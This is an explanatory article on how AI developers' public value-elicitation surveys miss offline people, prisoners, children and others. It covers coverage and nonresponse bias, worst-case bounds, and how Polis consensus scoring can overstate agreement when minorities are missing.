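# Reaching offline, incarcerated, child and other hard-to-survey people when AI developers ask the public about values

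## What is AI value elicitation, and what makes some people hard to survey?

AI value elicitation means asking people what an AI system should do, or which principles it should follow, to shape how the system behaves. The systems are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers' staff have made many of the decisions about how a model answers politically charged questions, when it refuses requests, and how blunt it is with people in distress. Value elicitation is a way to involve people outside the company. Participants are mostly adults whom developers can recruit online, while people without internet access, people in prison, children and many others rarely take part.

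AI developers ask the public about values in several ways. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had about a thousand US adults vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. They turned the statements that had support across opinion groups into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model to follow it. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four chatbot answers and explained their choices, and researchers used the disagreements to propose edits to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned criteria that the same participants had written and rated into scoring sheets for grading a model's answers. Anthropic has its model, Claude, interview people in their own language, and says the findings help shape how it builds Claude.

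A vote or a ranking is only indirect evidence of what a person values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Researchers also condense the answers heavily, as when Huang's team kept 95 distinct ideas from the 1,127 statements participants submitted. When so few ideas are kept, it matters a good deal who votes, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that a different population would have produced different scoring sheets.

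### From the public to a usable answer

Survey researchers have long studied how a sample's answers can misrepresent a larger population. They usually use the total survey error framework, which Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* traces to Groves and colleagues (2009), among others. The framework divides errors into problems with whom researchers talk to (representation) and problems with what they learn from those people (measurement). Either kind of problem alone is enough to give a bad estimate.

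The errors arise at successive steps, which are easiest to see by following one person. Joan, an imaginary 70-year-old, lives alone in an American town. She has a landline and subscribes to a newspaper but has no internet access. A developer wants to know how Americans think a chatbot should handle medical questions.

The developer starts by choosing a target population, meaning the people whose views it wants to describe. Joan belongs to it if the developer chooses US adults, but not if it chooses its own users. In the second case, her absence is not a statistical error, though it may be wrong for other reasons. Huang and colleagues argue that a project should name its public explicitly so that nobody assumes the results hold for everyone. Many researchers are imprecise about this. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers with public surveys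 on AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but the papers did not use "representative" consistently.

The researchers then need a sampling frame, the list or channel from which they draw respondents. For an online survey this is often an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for pay. Joan is not on the panel and cannot join it. Coverage error arises because some of the target population, like Joan, had no chance of selection. As Salganik explains in the *Representation* section of *Bit by Bit*, this gap distorts the result only when the people outside the frame differ systematically from those inside it.

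A survey's frame can easily fail to match its target. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI through an online panel. Its methods appendix defines the population as the US *internet* population aged 16 and over, but describes weighting the data (counting some respondents more and others less) to represent *all* US residents of that age. Joan is one of those residents but doesn't use the internet, so women of her age, state and schooling who do use it stand in for her in the results.

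The researchers select people from the frame to invite. In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero probability of selection, so a statistician can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the frame by chance alone. An opt-in panel gives no such guarantee, because its members selected themselves. If the frame listed only email addresses, Joan would have no chance of selection even in a random draw. *Bit by Bit* notes that even careful probability surveys rarely meet the conditions of the theory, because frames have gaps and some people do not answer.

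The margin of error reported with a survey covers only this element of luck. For Anthropic's survey it was ±0.6 percentage points nationally, which does not account for people like Joan. A larger sample would not reduce errors from an incomplete frame, nonresponse or distorted answers. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) applies total survey error to AI training and points out that only sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

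Suppose the developer instead draws a random sample of postal addresses, which gives Joan a chance of being selected, and she receives a letter. Groves and Couper's *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* describes the next steps as a nested sequence. The researchers must locate a person, make contact and ask them to take part, and the person then agrees, refuses or turns out to be unable to. Most of these steps are easy with Joan. People who live alone are generally hard to catch at home, but Groves and Couper note that older people living alone are an exception. If the letter directs her to a website, however, the survey will still miss her because she has no internet access. Nonresponse error arises when the selected people who don't answer differ from those who do. Joan's lack of internet access caused a coverage problem under the earlier design and causes a nonresponse problem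 under this one.

The two can also compound each other. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ballots to 10 million people to forecast the presidential election, taking most of the names from telephone directories and car registrations. During the Depression, the people on this list tended to be wealthier, and wealthier people tended to support the Republican, Alf Landon. Only 24% returned the ballot, and Landon's supporters were more likely to do so. Based on these 2.4 million replies, the magazine predicted that Landon would win, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide.

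Suppose finally that Joan agrees to help when an interviewer telephones. She has never used a chatbot, and she has to rank four long chatbot answers from memory after hearing them read aloud. Her ranking may reflect which answer came last more than what she thinks. This gap between what respondents think and what researchers record is called measurement error. Wording alone can make it large. *Bit by Bit* describes an experiment in which about 60% of respondents blamed individuals for crime when asked one version of a question, and about 60% blamed social conditions when asked another. Survey researchers also call it a mode effect when answers differ because a question was asked on screen, on paper, by telephone or in person.

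Huang's team got unusable answers in pilots, so it screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. This kept the answers usable but left part of the public out of the survey. Joan might have passed the screening, since having read news articles about generative AI was enough, but the recruiters had no way to ask her.

### Five ways of being hard to survey

Other people have trouble at different steps from Joan. Roger Tourangeau's chapter *Defining hard-to-survey populations* (2014) sorts the difficulties by the survey operation they affect. A population may be hard to sample, identify, find or contact, persuade, or interview. The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA)'s *Hard to Count Populations Brief* has a version for censuses that merges the first two into "hard to locate".

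Leonard (2023), in *Reconsidering Hard-to-Survey Populations, Representativity & Representation in Surveys*, supplies working criteria:

- People are hard to sample if no frame exists, or if using one would cost too much.
- They are hard to identify if the group is difficult to define, or if its members have reason to hide that they belong to it.
- They are hard to reach if they move often or live behind barriers, among which Leonard counts gatekeepers and unreliable internet.
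- They are hard to persuade if they are busy or have little trust.
- They are hard to interview if they have an impairment that calls for adaptation, limited literacy or command of the survey's language, or a status such as prisoner or child that obliges the researcher to get a gatekeeper's consent.

Leonard then links these difficulties to the error framework. Trouble selecting people leads to coverage and sampling error, and trouble reaching or persuading them leads to nonresponse. People who are hard to interview may drop out or give misleading answers.

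The table applies the classification to a typical online exercise. The entries are generalisations, and plenty of individuals will not fit them.

| Group | Sample | Identify | Find or contact | Persuade | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without internet access | Missing from online panels | Easy, by a simple question | Possible by post, telephone or visit | May think a survey on AI is not for them | May never have seen a chatbot |
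| People in prison | Missing from household lists | Easy, from prison records | Only through the authorities | May doubt that answers stay private | Gatekeeper's consent; sometimes limited literacy |
| Children | Missing from adult panels | Easy, by age | Through a parent or school | Parent and child must both agree | Gatekeeper's consent; wording to suit the age |
| Homeless people | No address to draw | Some conceal it because of stigma | Frequent moves | Often low trust | Illness or lack of a private place may interfere |
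| Speakers of small languages | Few lists record language | Depends on who counts as a speaker | Sometimes remote | Sometimes wary of outsiders | Translation and a bilingual interviewer |

Most rows have an entry in nearly every column, which matches experience in the field. Leonard lists the difficulties that past projects had in surveying six groups. Portuguese Germans, Afro-Germans and Afghan refugees in Turkey were hard to survey in all five ways. Privacy experts were hard to survey in four, though they are not a marginal group.

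Solving one of these difficulties usually leaves the others unsolved. To sample homeless people, researchers can use time-location sampling, in which interviewers go to places such as shelters and meal services at chosen times and select from whoever is there. This produces a sample without addresses, but it gives people no reason to trust the interviewer. A good translation lets speakers of a small language answer, but researchers still have to find them. Prisoners are easy to list, and the harder tasks are getting permission to survey them and then persuading them that a guard will not read their answers. Leonard therefore advises tackling such problems together.

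The methods literature is also uneven. By Leonard's count, the 2014 handbook has seven chapters on selecting people, eight on recruiting them and three on interviewing them. Having so few chapters on interviewing is awkward for value elicitation, where the interview is unusually demanding. Asking whether a person has a job is much simpler than asking how a machine should weigh honesty against kindness.

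Leonard objects to the label "hard to survey", asking for whom a group is hard to survey and with what methods. Joan, for example, is hard to survey mostly because of the decision to use a website. An interviewer at her door would find her at home and possibly glad of the company. But someone who moves every week and fears being found would be hard to survey through any channel.

### Excluded, unreachable or unwilling

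The classification shows at which step a survey loses someone, but not who could have prevented the loss. Separating three reasons for absence helps answer that question.

Some people are missing from surveys because a rule excludes them. OpenAI required its participants to read English, and acknowledges that this and other criteria introduced selection bias. A minimum age excludes children. Such rules often have a good reason, usually cost or data quality, but they can remain after that reason is gone. *Surveying Hard-to-Reach Populations in Comparative Perspective* (Smith, 2012) reports that almost all American pollsters left out Alaska and Hawaii before telephone surveys were introduced, and that most still did decades after telephone surveys became standard.

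Others are eligible, but the chosen channel does not reach them. Joan, for example, is eligible for a survey of US adults, but an online one will miss her. The distinction between missing people and excluding them is not always clear, because researchers may leave a place out of the design if it is expensive to reach. Smith gives the example of the British Social Attitudes Survey, whose interviewers did not work in Scotland north of the Caledonian Canal.

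Unwilling people are those who receive a survey request and decline it. How often people refuse depends heavily on place and topic. Smith reports that nonresponse in one round of the European Social Survey ranged from 26.8% in Slovakia to 54% in France. People on the margins are not necessarily more unwilling than others, and Leonard cites research suggesting that even vulnerable groups may be ready to take part through their phones.

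A developer can drop a rule that excludes people if it will pay for translation or for questions that a newcomer can follow. It can also pay to add a second survey channel. If people are unwilling to answer, it can lower the risk of answering, explain better why the subject matters and work through people they trust. If they still refuse, it has to accept their decision.

The three reasons also differ in the evidence they leave. An exclusion rule normally appears in the published methods, and researchers can count refusals if they kept a list of invitees. There is no record of a person whom the channel never reached. Groves and Couper point out that people whom nobody contacts make no decision that the survey organisation could know about, so their silence is not evidence that they did not want to be asked. One reason can also hide another. A developer might open its survey to prisoners,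 find that they cannot get online, arrange for paper forms, and only then discover how many of them want to answer.

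## Who has been left out of the AI value projects run so far?

Since 2023, AI developers and research groups have run several large projects to find out what people want from AI. Their target populations ranged from US adults to the whole world, but the organisers recruited nearly all participants online, often from pools of people who already take studies for pay. Joan, the imaginary 70-year-old without internet access, would have had little chance of joining any of them. Each project also excluded other people through its screening questions or its choice of countries and languages.

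### Screening out people unfamiliar with AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research lab, ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. Their target population was US adults, and Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 of them through the survey company PureSpectrum, balancing the sample on age, gender, income and geography. They had to rely on PureSpectrum's demographic data, which did not allow them to include race, so nobody can check whether the sample had too few Black or Latino Americans, or correct for it afterwards. The team also chose not to compare how different demographic groups voted, partly for privacy and partly because it did not want to claim that participants spoke for those groups.

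Recruits also had to pass two screening questions. They chose which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and which subjects they had read news articles about in the last four months. Both lists included generative AI among everyday subjects such as the economy. The paper's main text suggests that either reading about generative AI or discussing it was enough, but according to the appendix, the team invited only people who had done both. So Joan would not have passed just by reading about chatbots in her newspaper. She would also have needed to discuss them with a friend or relative in the past month, which is less likely for a person who lives alone.

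The team added the filter because its pilots had drawn more spam, and other attempts to educate participants about the topic had not solved the problem. Bad submissions take time to deal with, because someone has to read them. In the main study, participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions. Votes from people who don't know what a chatbot is would also be hard to interpret.

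Huang's team assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not heard of it, and passing the filter required more than having heard of it. People who take online surveys probably hear about new software earlier than others, so the share of panel members who failed the filter may have been lower than 42%, but it is unlikely to have been small.

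The filter also excludes careful people who have never heard of ChatGPT, while letting through some who know what it is but send spam because they are careless or only want the fee. A question about the instructions would have tested attention more directly. The project already had safeguards that excluded nobody. Pilot participants were often confused about what to propose, so the team added example statements, which helped. Participants also had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced nonsense. The team could have gone further by letting people unfamiliar with ChatGPT vote without submitting statements.

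Another option is to give people more time to learn. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, a study of members of the public in Nigeria, Japan and Germany. They deliberately chose participants with different levels of AI knowledge, who then discussed the future of generative AI in sessions of three and a half or six hours. This costs much more per person than an online vote. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend more education and more time for deliberation in communities that have had little contact with generative AI.

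The filter was a defensible shortcut for a first experiment, but it is harder to defend if a developer wants to present the result as the public's view, and the team called its list of principles the "Public" constitution. People who had never discussed AI by 2023 were part of that public, and many have probably used a chatbot since.

### Countries and languages

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part in OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025. Roughly a third lived in the US and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. OpenAI wants its systems to reflect the values of all the people it serves, a much wider group than the residents of 19 countries. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which channel it used to recruit participants.

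Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they had to read English well enough to compare four chatbot answers. In Chile or Japan, this requirement probably favours people with more schooling or with jobs that involve foreigners. OpenAI acknowledges the resulting selection bias and notes that the sample was small relative to the world's population. It also mentions "other criteria" but does not list them.

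OpenAI adds that its participants originally came from more than 50 countries. This widens the range of backgrounds but doesn't make up for the countries where nobody took part. A person who grew up in Lebanon and now lives in the Netherlands can say something about Lebanese values, but they left Lebanon and now use AI under Dutch conditions.

OpenAI had a model apply the Model Spec to rank the same chatbot answers as the study's participants, who agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes to the Model Spec that came out of these disagreements, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. The Model Spec governs how the models answer people who write in Hindi or Swahili and read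 no English, but those people had no say in the changes. Their exclusion matters more for political or sexual content, where norms differ a good deal between countries, than it would for something like honesty.

There is some evidence that the participants were not very unusual. Hitzig and colleagues turned their criteria into scoring sheets, then later tested them on 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. When the sheets scored one chatbot answer above another, both groups preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. However, the new participants were also people such a study could recruit, so the test can't show whether the sheets would suit anyone else. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the shortened sheets often reflect the dominant perspectives among the participants.

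PRISM, a reusable dataset, has a similar language limit. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and included samples matched to the UK and US censuses. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what these participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and the researchers treat them as first thoughts that may not be carefully considered.

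Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe their data as covering 75 countries, but they acknowledge that the participants came from only one country in Africa and two in South America. The larger number may include countries of birth, as OpenAI's figure of 50 does. Either way, the coverage of poorer countries is thin, and they say the sample is not globally representative. This also limits their regional results. They report, for example, that respondents from sub-Saharan Africa were 8 percentage points less likely to ask for diverse viewpoints, but a single country can't represent the region.

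Their results by education are more useful here. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. The analysis was exploratory, so these numbers may not hold up. If they do, a rule that favours educated people would change which principles rank highest. An English requirement probably favours them outside English-speaking countries.

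Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale consider finding more representative samples "relatively straightforward", at least compared with deciding what a model should be aligned to. This may be true of adding more countries to an online panel, but it is much less true of reaching people who are in prison or have no internet access.

### A sample of the world

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* has tried harder than the other projects to cover the world. According to the project's page, participants come from the opt-in panel of the company Prolific. They discuss and vote on questions about AI on Remesh, an online discussion platform, in sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. The results are meant for AI developers, governments and researchers, and partner organisations can add their own questions. The organisers held seven rounds in the project's first year, with about 1,000 participants in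 each.

*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study on Prolific's website, describes the recruitment in more detail. Prolific divided the world into regions and gave each a share of the places equal to its share of the world's population, such as 8.5% for Southeast Asia. It also balanced the sample by sex and country in regions where it had many members, but filled places first come, first served where it had few. Participants could use any of seven languages, with automatic translation between them. Seven languages can cover a large part of the world's population, but they leave out most of the small languages whose speakers are already hard to survey.

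In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, a summary of the first year, the organisers describe the participants as "a representative sample of the globe". They have also published a way to check such claims. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* is a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a sample matches a population:

score = 1 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

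Here pᵢ is group i's share of the sample, and qᵢ is its share of the population. Suppose a population is split evenly between two countries, but 80% of a survey's respondents come from one of them. Each country's share is then off by 0.3. The two errors add up to 0.6, and half of that is 0.3, so the score is 0.7. Matching the population exactly would require replacing 30% of the respondents with people from the underrepresented country.

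The paper *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) applies this score to the seven rounds. Global Dialogues does very well on gender, with scores above 0.97, and fairly well on continents, at about 0.83. It averages only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because the world probably has more such combinations than a round has participants. But the participants also came from only 50 to 70 countries. The first-come, first-served places may have made this worse, since the countries with the most Prolific members could fill a whole region's share.

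The score also doesn't reflect some of the most important gaps. Hadfield and Konya (2025), who developed the index, base it on population figures for country, gender, age, religion, and whether people live in a city or the countryside, but not for internet access or language. A survey could therefore get a perfect score without including anyone who is offline, as long as it included people who were online and matched them on those characteristics.

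The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly, and that three-quarters of employees are expected to use AI at work at least weekly. These numbers may be accurate for people who take online studies, but they are less believable for the whole world, because many people have no internet access.

### Asking only the people who use the product

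In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on Claude.ai, its chatbot website, to be interviewed by its model Claude. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted, using 70 languages. In *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic says it believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study so far. Language excluded far fewer people than in the other projects, and the main condition for taking part was having an account.

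Some participants would have been hard to reach in other ways. One was living in a homeless shelter in the US and used AI to plan a marketing business. Another, in Ukraine, cannot speak and had built a text-to-speech tool with Claude's help. A survey that sampled home addresses would have missed the first, and a telephone interviewer might have struggled to interview the second. So recruiting through a product can reach people whom traditional surveys miss, but only if they already use the product.

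The participants were still very unevenly distributed across regions. About 23,000 came from North America and 15,000 from Western Europe, together nearly half of the total. About 5,000 came from South Asia and 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa, although both regions have far more inhabitants than North America. A large sample does not correct for bias in who chose to open an account.

Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who had found Claude valuable enough to keep using it. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have made the answers more positive. Overall, 67% of participants viewed AI positively, and at least 60% did in every country. People in lower- and middle-income countries tended to be more positive than average. One of several explanations Anthropic offers is that its users there are probably early adopters who like new technology.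 This makes comparing countries risky. Where few people use Claude, those who do may be especially unlike their neighbours, so a difference between two countries may only reflect how unusual the users are in each.

Such a study leaves out people who don't use AI, including those who avoid it because they dislike it, even though they too can lose a job to AI or have a decision about them made with its help. Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, the Anthropic Public Record, gives some idea of how much their absence matters. Anthropic published the survey in June 2026 and describes it as the first time the company has spoken to the general public. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, who include people who don't use AI but not people who are offline.

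AI users and non-users differed widely on some questions. Anthropic found that 70% of people who don't use AI at all worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. Among people who never use AI at work, 62% feared that people will come to depend on AI for their thinking, compared with 46% of daily users. The heaviest users, about 6% of Americans, were also markedly less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. They were younger than the public as a whole and more often male, urban and college-educated, so experience with AI may not have caused these differences.

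On other questions, leaving out non-users would have made little difference. Among the heaviest users, 74% wanted the government to be involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. A survey of only the heaviest users would therefore have been about right on regulation but would have underestimated fear of job losses, and this would have been hard to predict. The evidence about how people want AI to behave is also indirect, because most of these questions were about AI's effects on society. People who disagree about those effects may still want a chatbot to answer a medical question in the same way.

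### Answers that no person wrote

As well as leaving people out, online panels can let in participants who are not people. Panel members get paid for each survey, so someone who automates the work can earn from many surveys at once. Early programs clicked at random and were easy to catch, but a language model can write a fluent answer to an open question, give consistent details about an invented life and pass a simple attention check. Huang's team complained of spam in 2023 but did not report whether software had written any of it.

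AI-written answers are a particular problem for value elicitation because a developer may end up training its next model partly on a previous model's output while believing it came from the public. These answers could also hide a gap in the sample. If a program answered as a 70-year-old woman in a rural area, the organisers would think they had filled their quota.

A familiarity filter like the one in Collective Constitutional AI would not stop a language model, which can choose the right options, but stricter checks can exclude real people. Checks on writing style or typing speed may wrongly flag people who write in a second language, use a screen reader or get help from a relative. Identity documents would be harder to fake, but some people don't have them and others have good reasons not to show them. An organiser who tightens the checks should count the people rejected and offer them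 another way to prove that they are real, such as a telephone call.

### Exclusions by project

The table sorts the exclusions by cause. A rule is a condition that participants had to meet, and a channel is the way the organisers recruited people or collected their answers. A dash means no exclusion of that kind appears in the project's description.

Children are missing from most of the table because few project descriptions discuss age limits. The Anthropic Public Record accepted people aged 16 and over, and none of the projects set out to survey anyone younger. Global Dialogues asked adults about children's use of AI, and 73.1% of them supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to it. A developer could easily base a chatbot rule on that result without asking any children.

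| Project | Participants | Left out by rule | Left out by channel | Left out by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | 1,002 US adults | Under-18s; people who had not both read about and discussed generative AI | People without internet access or outside PureSpectrum's reach | People unable to read statements in English |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers | – | People who don't do paid tasks online; most of Africa and South America | People who don't speak English |
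| OpenAI's collective alignment study (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | People who did not meet other, unlisted criteria | Residents of all other countries | People who don't read English |
| Global Dialogues (since 2025) | About 1,000 per round, in 50 to 70 countries | – | People outside Prolific's pool, including everyone offline | People who use none of the seven languages |
| Anthropic's interviews (December 2025) | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | People without a Claude.ai account | Account holders who missed the one-week invitation | Few, as participants used 70 languages |
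| Anthropic Public Record (late 2025) | 51,993 people in the US | Under-16s | People without internet access or outside YouGov's panel | – |

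## How much can a missing group change the result?

When a survey misses a group, the error in the overall figure depends on how large the group is and how far its opinions differ from everyone else's. For people outside the sampling frame, the formula is:

coverage bias = share not covered × (figure for covered people − figure for uncovered people)

Suppose 40% of the people a survey covers agree with a statement, but only 17% of the people it misses would agree. UK figures on AI contain a gap this large. If the survey misses 5% of the population, the error is 0.05 × 23 points, or about 1 percentage point. If it misses 25%, the error is about 6 points, so the survey result is 40% when the true figure is about 34%.

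A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. The smaller error is within that margin, while the larger one is almost twice the margin. The same online survey can therefore be good enough in a country where nearly everyone has internet access and misleading in one where a quarter of people don't.

The error also differs from question to question. If the gap were 3 points instead of 23, missing a quarter of the population would shift the result by less than 1 point. When a survey misses several groups, the errors may add up or partly cancel out.

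### Low response rates

Among the people who do receive an invitation, some are more likely to answer than others. Survey statisticians call a person's likelihood of answering their response propensity. It depends on things like the topic, the length of the questionnaire and the payment, so the same person may answer one survey and ignore another. The resulting bias is roughly:

nonresponse bias ≈ covariance between response propensity and opinion ÷ average response propensity

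The covariance measures how much willingness to answer and the opinion vary together, and the average propensity is the response rate. Suppose half of a population trusts chatbots. People who trust them have a 12% chance of answering a survey about AI, and everyone else has an 8% chance. If the survey invites 1,000 people, 60 who trust chatbots and 40 who don't will answer. The response rate is 10%, and the survey reports that 60% trust chatbots, which is 10 points too high. The formula gives the same error, since the covariance is 0.01 and 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.10.

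If both halves had a 10% chance of answering, the survey would be right on average even though 90% of people didn't answer. If the chances were 90% and 60%, the response rate would be 75%, but the survey would again report 60%. A low response rate leaves more room for bias, but it doesn't prove there is any. Coverage error is the extreme case, in which some people have no chance of answering.

The US National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) collects evidence that fits this arithmetic. A compilation of 59 studies found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. Separately, a quick survey with a 25% response rate and a more thorough one with a 50% response rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. This suggests that missing the people who answer only when researchers try harder makes little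 difference to most results, but it can't show what people who would have ignored both surveys think.

There are also clear cases of bias. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the census, which nearly everyone answered. In the US, people who volunteer answer surveys more often than people who don't, so falling response rates have probably made volunteers increasingly overrepresented. This happens even within demographic groups, so ordinary weighting can't correct it.

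A survey about AI may have a similar problem. People who find AI interesting are probably more willing to spend 20 minutes answering questions about it, and they may also want different things from it.

### Worst-case bounds

Both formulas require information that researchers usually lack, because they don't know what the missing people think. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show what a poll can establish without any assumptions about them. The lowest possible figure is the one in which every missing person disagrees, and the highest is the one in which they all agree:

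- lowest = share reached × agreement among people reached
- highest = lowest + share missing

If 60% of the people reached agree and 25% of the population is missing, agreement across the whole population could be as low as 45% (0.75 × 60%) if none of the missing people agree, or as high as 70% (45% + 25%) if they all do. The range is always as wide as the missing share, so surveying more of the people who can already be reached does not narrow it.

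If a pollster has to give a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the range, here 57.5%. It can be wrong by at most 12.5 points, while the usual estimate of 60% can be wrong by 15. *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* (Manski, 2016) reviews similar ranges for official statistics, which agencies commonly publish as single numbers.

The bounds can be too wide to be useful. For a presidential poll in 2024, the *New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters, interviewed 1,532 (about 1.4%), and reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, about 54% preferred Donald Trump. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Neither extreme is plausible, so anyone who uses such a poll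 relies on assumptions about the nonrespondents, whether or not they state them.

Dominitz and Manski therefore also calculate narrower ranges for pollsters who know something about the missing people. In the example with 25% missing, suppose researchers have good reason to think that between 30% and 80% of the missing people agree. The true figure then lies between 52.5% and 65%, so a majority agrees.

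A developer can also ask how unusual the missing people would have to be to change its decision. Here, fewer than 20% of them would have to agree for the majority to disappear. Agreement that low may be implausible for a rule about honesty but quite possible for one about sharing data with the police.

### How the votes are combined

Value elicitation projects use percentages to choose principles, so the effect of a missing group also depends on how the projects combine votes. Suppose 90% of people in each of two large groups agree with a statement, and 50% agree in a small group that makes up 5% of the public. Including the small group lowers average agreement from 90% to 88%. The statement easily wins a majority vote either way, and would even if everyone in the small group opposed it.

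In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues used a rule that gives small groups much more influence. Their participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and respond to each other's with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Polis sorts participants into opinion groups and calculates a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

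group-aware consensus = agreement in group 1 × agreement in group 2 × …

For the two large groups, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, above the effective threshold of 0.723 for entering the constitution. Including the small group lowers the score to 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, far below the threshold.

This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because adding a group would also have lowered the 0.723 threshold. Huang's team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, and the threshold was the score at which it stopped. An additional group lowers nearly every score, since even a group that agrees at a rate of 0.9 would reduce 0.81 to 0.729. A statement would lose its place only if the small group liked it less than the competing statements.

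*Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the consensus score lets even one small, united group block a statement. The calculation adds one agreement and two votes to each group's count, which makes the scores of tiny groups less extreme. If a group consists of three people who all disagree, its agreement rate is 1/5, or 0.2, and the overall score in the guide's example falls from 0.81 to 0.162.

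Remesh, the platform used for Global Dialogues, has a related rule. It scores a statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026, *The Structure of Bridging*). The organisers typically choose these groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project.

| Rule | Small group missing | Small group included |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 90% | 88% |
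| Majority vote | Passes | Passes |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Lowest agreement in any group | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Leaving a group out can move an average in either direction. Under the two group-based rules, it can raise a statement's score but not lower it, if the other groups stay the same. So a project that uses these rules to protect minorities will tend to overstate consensus if it fails to recruit them.

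### Minorities inside larger clusters

Recruiting a minority may not be enough either. Polis groups people by their votes, not their demographics, so a minority can block a statement only if its members end up in a cluster of their own.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software groups participants by their votes. It records each agreement as 1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0. If a person did not see a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together. The k-means algorithm divides the map into two to five clusters, and the software uses the number that separates them best.

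Huang's project produced two clusters. Suppose each had 500 people and one included 50 people from a minority. If half of the minority and 90% of everyone else agree with a statement, agreement in the mixed cluster is 86%. The score is 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77, so the statement still passes the threshold. If those 50 people had formed their own cluster, the score would have been 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.405.

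*Mining the Minoria* (2024) tested whether k-means clustering could find underrepresented groups in several datasets, including one on college admissions. The clusters did not isolate the minorities, whose share of each cluster was about the same as their share of the whole dataset. These data were not votes on statements, and a minority that votes very differently from everyone else would be easier to find. But many of the people missing from AI surveys, such as prisoners or people without internet access, may disagree with each other on most questions and have distinctive views on only a few.

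Polis also removes people who voted on fewer than seven statements. Close to 2,000 people took part in a Taiwanese consultation on the taxi service Uber, but 1,238 remained in the analysis. This rule avoids using too little information to place people on the map, but it may exclude people who read slowly or tire quickly.

The clusters themselves can be unreliable. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the published clusters could not be reproduced from the votes, because the software builds each clustering partly on the previous one. Gelauff suggests that organisers reanalyse the complete data after voting ends.

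Blair and colleagues give an example of how much the clustering can matter, using approval votes that researchers collected during the 2007 French presidential election. Participants could approve of as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. The centrist François Bayrou had broad support, and 47% of participants approved of him, but he came 11th under group-aware consensus because of how the voters clustered.

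They then hid some of the votes to see whether the ranking would change. When they kept only a few votes, chosen to imitate how Polis selects statements, the ranking was negatively correlated with the one from the complete data. This could be a problem for Collective Constitutional AI, where 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, only about 14% of all possible votes. But its participants agreed on most statements, and the most popular ones would probably score well however the participants were clustered.

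To score a statement, Blair and colleagues propose dividing participants into supporters and opponents of each of the other statements in turn, then averaging the statement's scores over all these divisions. In their tests, this method was much less sensitive to missing votes. It would still give little weight to a minority that differs from other participants on only one or two statements. If a developer is worried about a particular group, it is safer to record who belongs to it and report that group's agreement separately.

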